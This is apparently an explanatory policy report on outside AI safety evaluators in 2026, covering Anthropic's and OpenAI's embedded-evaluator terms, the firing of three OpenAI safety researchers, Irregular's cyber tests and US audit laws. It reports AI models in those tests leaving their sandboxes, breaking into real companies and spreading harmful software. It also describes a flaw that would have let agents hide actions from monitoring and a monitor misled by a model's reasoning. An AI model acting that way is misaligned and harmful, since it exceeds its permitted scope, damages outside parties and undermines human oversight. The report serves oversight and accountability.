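The terms at Anthropic below come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those at OpenAI come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means these sources do not give the term.

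| Developer and assessor | Task | Team and length | Access | Publication and redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no end date given | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
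| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | One review | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, alignment and safeguards | Five-year investment plan | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
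| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring, agreed only provisionally | — | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | — | — | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | — | — | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

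Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR may decide what to look for in the training run, but OpenAI and METR agreed in advance which run to use.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Faculty directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. The coverage of the other six agreements does not mention fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% at which other fields treat a client as a threat to independence. That amount could still be a large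 part of the income of Faculty, which does the evaluating.

Accenture is also a major customer. Stanciuc notes that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Under the strict definition, a third party neither makes nor buys the product, so it is doubtful whether Faculty qualifies. Accenture has reason to want Claude to be safe, but it also sells AI-based services and could lose business if its evaluators published an alarming report.

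Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles consultancy. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also mentions a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may find faults that nobody else would, but a notified body under the EU's AI Act could not advise a developer in this way and then assess the same system.

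### Anthropic's three tiers

CNA reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, it sees more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly. The third adds access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first.

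SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

Anthropic decides whether SecureBio's review of its safeguards is published, and then whether SecureBio moves up a tier. This gives an evaluator that wants to be promoted a reason to soften its criticism. A trial period is reasonable, because an evaluator that doesn't yet understand a developer's systems may mistake a harmless test for a dangerous failure, and one with poor security could leak instructions for making a weapon. But Anthropic could guard against both by correcting errors and redacting dangerous details, without approving the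 whole report.

METR's position is much stronger, though Anthropic still withholds the architecture, or network design, of its models. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's behaviour without knowing its design. But the design can determine whether a model reasons in text that people can read, so METR may find some safety questions hard to answer.

### OpenAI's rule on what employees say

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, whose report the station carried, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

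Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a system for spotting bad behaviour was switched off for a week in October. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the story, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it doesn't have those records, it can only write that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant, and readers won't learn what the engineer said.

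The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and a published report should not present rumours as findings. A good investigator would look for confirmation anyway. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the records don't show, such as a manager's instruction to ignore a warning. Apollo will often be unable to confirm such a fact independently, in which case OpenAI decides whether it becomes public.

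The requirement to involve OpenAI may be worse for someone who wants to report a problem. An employee who is not on the approved list and suspects a manager of hiding a failure cannot talk to Apollo about it confidentially. That person could still use other whistleblowing channels, but an on-site evaluator should be one of the easiest people to tell.

### What the evaluators have published

The first results came from a pilot at OpenAI that ran from July 21 to August 11, before the September pledges. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Both worked with an escort, on devices that stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.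 OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose whether it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in the future.

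METR's work at Anthropic produced two reports on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the investigation took 11 weeks, so it must have begun by about August 20, well before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access.

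METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index was Anthropic's own version of one published by the research group Epoch AI, but it covered several unreleased models that an evaluator working from public models would have missed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason for the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI itself. METR also drew on interviews and informal polls of employees. Those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

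In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which differed in a way that no test of a finished model would have revealed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.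 The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have learned more from "about 2".

The reports also show that a developer can withhold a lot even without a veto. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check it.

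Redaction was always likely to be heavy on this subject, because a competitor could use evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research to speed up its own. An assessment of whether staff followed the safety rules before a release should need less redaction. If Anthropic redacts most of the evidence there too, protecting trade secrets will be a less convincing explanation.

OpenAI's November agreements will take longer to produce results. If Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

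### Comparing the terms with proposed standards

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed a public letter asking that outside evaluators have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

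| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of findings | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence and what Apollo publishes from interviews |
| Broad access | Mostly, with three exclusions | No: agreed claims, models and periods |
| Private interviews with staff | METR interviewed staff; how privately is unclear | Approved staff only |
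| Openness about redactions | Yes | Yes |

Both agreements are strongest on openness about redactions, which was missing from METR and Redwood's summer pilot. Protection against retaliation is a bigger gap, since the reports on the contracts mention none for an evaluator that publishes a harsh report or for an employee who helps the evaluator.

Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, Faculty would have to disclose Anthropic's payments and Accenture's use of Claude Code as conflicts of interest. If The Information's report is right, Goodfire should disclose that OpenAI considered buying it. Journalists have already reported these facts, but someone who reads only the evaluator's report should find them there.

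*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has more detailed rules on independence. Anthropic is stricter on shareholdings, saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, while the paper would bar only the lead auditor from doing so. The agreements are weaker on limiting the developer's influence over the work, which the paper criticised in earlier contracts. OpenAI and the assessor still agree on the scope in advance.

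The paper also ranks audits by how much confidence they can support. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks that would work even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the paper as the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched to promote the kind of audits the paper describes.

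Apollo's four-month pilot on agreed claims probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. METR's broader and apparently open-ended access at Anthropic could support a higher level. Both fall well short of the top because the evaluators depend on the developer to give them genuine and complete records. Even a cooperative developer can give an evaluator incomplete records, as the missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation show.

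### METR's ties and its size

METR is the only organisation working inside both companies, so doubts about its independence affect much of the evidence. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2022 the center received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. At least one critic has argued that these ties mean METR is not independent of Anthropic.

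These ties weaken METR's independence in appearance, because an informed outsider could reasonably ask about them, but they do not show that anyone influenced its findings. The grant was several years old by 2026 and came from a foundation, not a developer. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It could reduce doubts about its independence by keeping anyone with close personal ties to Anthropic's leaders away from its work there.

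The November reports are better evidence of how independent METR is in practice. METR wrote that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold, and told readers that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. An evaluator that wanted mainly to please its host would have left out at least one of those two statements. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is weaker evidence of independence. It is not clearly against the company's interests, because Amodei had been arguing the same thing in public.

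The team's small size may be a more serious weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that employee-level access gives evaluators as many documents as an employee receives, and that time spent reading them will leave little for their own tests. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replies that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Another security specialist, John Strand, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

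Krell is right if METR tries to watch everything. A six-person team can do useful work on a few well-chosen questions, as the November reports show, but METR spent 11 weeks on one of them. If METR has published nothing about a subject, that doesn't mean it looked and found nothing wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Disclosing those limits would help readers avoid this mistake, but the team would still be too small to watch everything.

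Work at OpenAI will stretch METR's staff further. If the developers bar anyone embedded at one company from working at the other, METR will need two separate teams, and no specialist will be able to compare the two companies' practices from the inside. Such comparisons are one of the more valuable things an outside evaluator could do.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, after Altman's pledge and before the November agreements. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

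OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which was told by people familiar with the matter that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a longer statement on October 9, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI did not publish details of the breach and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

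The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

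Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this which account is right, and both could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have shared more than OpenAI's procedures allowed. OpenAI may also have enforced a vague rule against people whose criticism had become a nuisance. It could let an outside lawyer or regulator examine its evidence confidentially, which would protect its secrets and the employees' privacy.

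The dismissals affect embedded evaluation whichever account is true. An OpenAI engineer who gets a question from METR now has to wonder which answer could get them fired. If OpenAI had published a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and had shown that the three broke it, other employees would at least know what they were allowed to say. The approved list partly solves this problem because the people on it know they may talk, but everyone else has more reason to stay quiet.

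The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors named in November. The terms give more support to their broader worry that OpenAI would retreat from its promise of embedded evaluation.

### Narrower access, and access that a developer can withdraw

Altman promised "employee-like access", but Apollo's contract limits it to agreed claims and approved colleagues. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, according to the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She added that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

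Access to Slack matters because people write things there that they would not put in a report. A risk assessment might record that a model passed a test, while that week's messages might show that it passed on the fourth attempt, after someone had changed the scoring. An assessor who sees only the documents OpenAI selects cannot easily discover this.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad of the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning that commitment. The accord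 is much easier to satisfy, because it does not specify how much access evaluators should get.

The lack of standards explains some caution, but Anthropic had given METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff a month earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic has not fully kept its pledge either. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, but SecureBio still needs the company's approval to publish.

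Both companies can also end the arrangements. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood, for example, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. But they stood by their findings, praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

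A bank cannot remove its examiners, because the law gives them the right to be there. Anthropic and OpenAI could give evaluators weaker protection by contract, for example by fixing the length of their stay in advance and agreeing to publish the reason if the company ends it early. An evaluator could then publish a damaging report partway through its stay and remain at the company.

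## Cyber tests that reached real companies: the testing firm Irregular

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The immediate cause was an internet connection that should have been closed, not a conflict of interest. A good contract can protect an evaluator from a developer's pressure, but the evaluator also needs to be competent at running tests. It has to set up a test correctly, keep the test from harming outsiders, notice when something goes wrong, and work out which earlier results the fault affected.

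Irregular's credentials looked strong. The Tel Aviv company was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs and raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* attributes trust in the company's tests to its staff's expertise in AI, cybersecurity and evaluation theory.

### How the models reached real systems

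The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises and similar tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden information. The model is supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Because Anthropic wanted to measure what its models could do, they ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

Irregular was involved in all three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but the test environment was online. In one incident, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one, and Claude got into the real company's database. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident,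 from January, in a test built by Irregular.

The other developers reported similar events. An OpenAI model attacked a website whose name matched its fictional target, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google said Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

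Two other incidents that became public that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw in a closed environment, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Claude internet access in its own test.

The dates for OpenAI and Meta come partly from Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, and those for Google from the Hindustan Times article *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A dash means the coverage gives no date.

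| Developer | Date of the tests | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | A further review, after it found missed records in August | September |
| OpenAI | — | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | — | Irregular told it | August 5 |
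| Google | May | Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July | September 18 |

Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic, which had begun its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, about six months after the earliest known incident.

The fault may also have made some of the measurements unreliable. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. The exercise may have been impossible to complete as intended in those runs, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked ability.

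### One faulty test or several

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and the developers' announcements all refer to it. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's post mostly describes the one where the fictional company shared its name with a real company. Irregular says it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the real website was not widely known.

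Both accounts could be true if several scenarios shared one wrong setting, but Irregular has not said whether they did. A developer who relied on the results can discard those from the faulty scenario and keep the rest if only one was faulty. But if several were, Irregular's general procedure for isolating tests failed, and the developer needs to know which other tests depended on it.

*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media column by a security specialist, recommends that customers' contracts let them find out whether their tests used a faulty configuration if the evaluator later discovers a fault in its equipment. To make this possible, the evaluator would have to record each test's configuration.

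### Who was responsible for isolation

Irregular built the test environments, so isolating them was primarily its job. The developers describe the failure differently:

- Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".
- OpenAI referred to a misconfiguration in the testing environment.
- Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".
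- Google said it had worked with its partner on changes to the tests, and did not consider Gemini's behaviour a sign of misalignment.

Irregular accepts that it made a mistake. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on November 3 that isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the company solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The incidents took place over several months, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of them.

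In these statements, the companies agree that something was misconfigured, but they all have reputations to protect. A developer looks better if its supplier made the mistake than if its model behaved recklessly. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. But after closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that Claude had behaved recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

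No independent investigator appears to have published findings yet. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. In describing the terms, Anthropic does not mention access to Irregular's staff or configuration records. Without that access, METR may be able to explain what Claude did and what Anthropic overlooked, but not why the connection was open.

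### Seven weeks between the first and last disclosures

Irregular says it told the affected developers at about the same time, but the public heard about OpenAI's incident within a week and about Google's after seven weeks. Google confirmed its incident only when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

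On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular later said that it had already told every affected developer by then, which would include Google, and that it had waited for its customers to comment first out of respect for their processes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the sequence of events.

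Waiting a few days can be reasonable, since victims should hear before the newspapers do, but the seven-week wait let a paying client decide when the public learned about the assessor's own mistake. Meanwhile, other customers and governments could not tell how widespread the fault was. An assessor could avoid this by announcing that it had a fault, when it began and how many clients it affected, without naming the clients.

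### Anthropic's halt and its new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and soon restarted the internal ones. The outside ones had resumed by August 31, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so they were halted for at most five and a half weeks. This halt applied to outside cyber tests of unreleased models in general, not only Irregular's, so evaluators with sound equipment lost access too.

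Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- **Isolation.** By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Anthropic and the evaluator discuss any exception in advance.
- **Trial runs.** The evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise can be solved.
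- **Scope.** The instructions state which systems and actions the exercise allows. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor watches each run and, if the model goes beyond the scope, ends the run and alerts a person.

These conditions will probably make outside tests slower and more expensive. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. If the new checks took a day, they would use a third to a half of that time, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Developers would have to book evaluators earlier, or each evaluator would complete fewer tests. Small firms may also struggle to build monitoring that works during a test.

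The ban on internet access could also make some results less informative. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI has also argued for controlled access in some tests. Anthropic allows such access, but an evaluator must first work with Anthropic to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope.

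The chief technology officer of the IT company Advania UK argues in TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the industry depends on a small and overstretched group of specialist evaluators. The incidents support the claim that developers rely on few evaluators, since four large developers used the same firm and one fault reached all of them. They are weaker evidence of a shortage, because the developers may have chosen Irregular because they liked its tests rather than for lack of alternatives.

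### Which rule would have caught the fault

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 might have helped, because a good assessor could have asked how Irregular confirmed that a test was offline and might have noticed if it had no reliable procedure. But AI testing has few agreed methods to accredit, and occasional visits probably wouldn't reveal that someone had chosen the wrong setting for one set of tests.

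Certifying the staff as penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, would probably not have revealed the open connection, because breaking into systems takes different skills from keeping a model contained. According to SC Media's column, the usual rules for penetration tests, such as listing targets and excluded systems, assume that the environment works as both sides expect.

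Those rules could still have reduced the damage. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published harmful software, stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

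The developers' own vetting had the best chance of catching the fault, because they chose Irregular and could inspect the records of their models' behaviour. Anthropic's vetting missed it for months. The company admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, but an evaluator with that expertise could still leave a connection open.

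An evaluator that followed the August conditions would probably have caught the fault, because it would have tested the connection before starting. Testing beforehand is much more reliable than looking for the consequences afterwards. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006, so someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But if the connection was open throughout an affected test, trying to reach an outside website would have revealed it every time.

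These conditions still rely on the evaluator to do the check. A developer could require the result of an automatic connection test, run from inside the environment, before releasing the model to the evaluator. An accreditation body could then check whether the evaluator uses that procedure consistently.

### Shared responsibility and a new kind of test

Irregular's customers also made mistakes. Anthropic gave Claude false information about its internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have validated the connection and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Tight deadlines may also have left Irregular little time for checks, though the companies have not said who set the deadlines.

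So Meta's statement is too simple to explain the incidents in general, even if it correctly identifies the technical error. But the developers' mistakes do not make Irregular's procedures adequate. Developers hire a specialist partly because they expect it to understand its own equipment better than they do.

Irregular's other defence is that the work is new and difficult. Its monitoring software has to find forbidden attacks among thousands of permitted ones, and Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. NIST, the US standards agency, describes AI tools for reviewing test transcripts as "still relatively nascent". One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

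This explains why the incidents were hard to spot, but not why the connection was open. Before the July disclosures, UK AISI had warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* about the danger of testing agents without adequate isolation, and had offered tools for isolating them. Checking whether a computer can reach the internet requires no new science. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, though it warns that this may not remain true as models improve.

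## American laws that license, register or require outside assessors

The developers that hired Irregular judged its competence themselves. Several American laws and bills would give governments a role in such decisions. A law can create demand for assessors by requiring developers to hire an outside one, or affect supply by setting conditions that assessors must meet. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an auditor, California has passed two laws about assessors, and a bill in Congress would both require developers to hire outside assessors and set conditions for those assessors.

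### Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the main section of the Act. A company that first meets these criteria after that date has 90 days before the requirement takes effect.

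The main section requires the developer to publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

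Because developers write their own frameworks, much of this audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. If a framework calls for extra safeguards when a model raises beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 20 percentage points, the auditor can check that staff ran the test and acted on the result without deciding whether 20 points was a sensible limit. The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer has announced that its model gives beginners no meaningful help, the auditor may have to examine the evidence for that claim, which takes an evaluator's skills as well as an auditor's.

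The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act sets no minimum years of experience or number of past audits, and no state body approves auditors in advance. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although Brundage and colleagues found no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. They also moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

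The Act bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a commercial relationship like Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code would. The Act has no general ban on consultancy and no waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. The audit report must name the audit team, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

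The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read the materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. This right is a stronger guarantee than Apollo has at OpenAI, where the two sides agree on which claims and periods Apollo may examine, but it does not mention interviews with staff.

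Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have thought officials might obtain one. However, the audit provisions give officials no clear right to an unredacted report. METR's experience at Anthropic, where the company redacted most of the best evidence, suggests that the lack of a clear right could matter a great deal.

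### If a developer cannot find an auditor

The audit provisions have no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor, whereas the EU's code of practice excuses developers that cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. A developer without an auditor would be breaking Illinois law, but it could keep selling its model because the Act does not make an audit a condition of release.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company just large enough to be covered and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The attorney general might also choose not to penalise a developer that had seriously tried to find an auditor. The main consequence of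 having no auditor would probably be embarrassment, which gives developers some reason to book one early but little reason to delay a model.

The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could sign a contract in December 2028 and publish the first report well into 2029. The audit provisions also don't prohibit several developers from using the same auditor. Even a small number of firms could therefore cover the market, but developers with the same auditor would share any blind spot it had.

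### New York left the audit out

Neither New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nor SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo on state bills, reports that an earlier draft of the RAISE Act required a yearly third-party audit with a signed certification from the lead auditor. The next draft dropped the audit and instead required test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Such records help only if somebody has the access and money to repeat the tests. In September 2025, California lawmakers deleted from SB 53 a similar audit requirement that was due to start in 2030.

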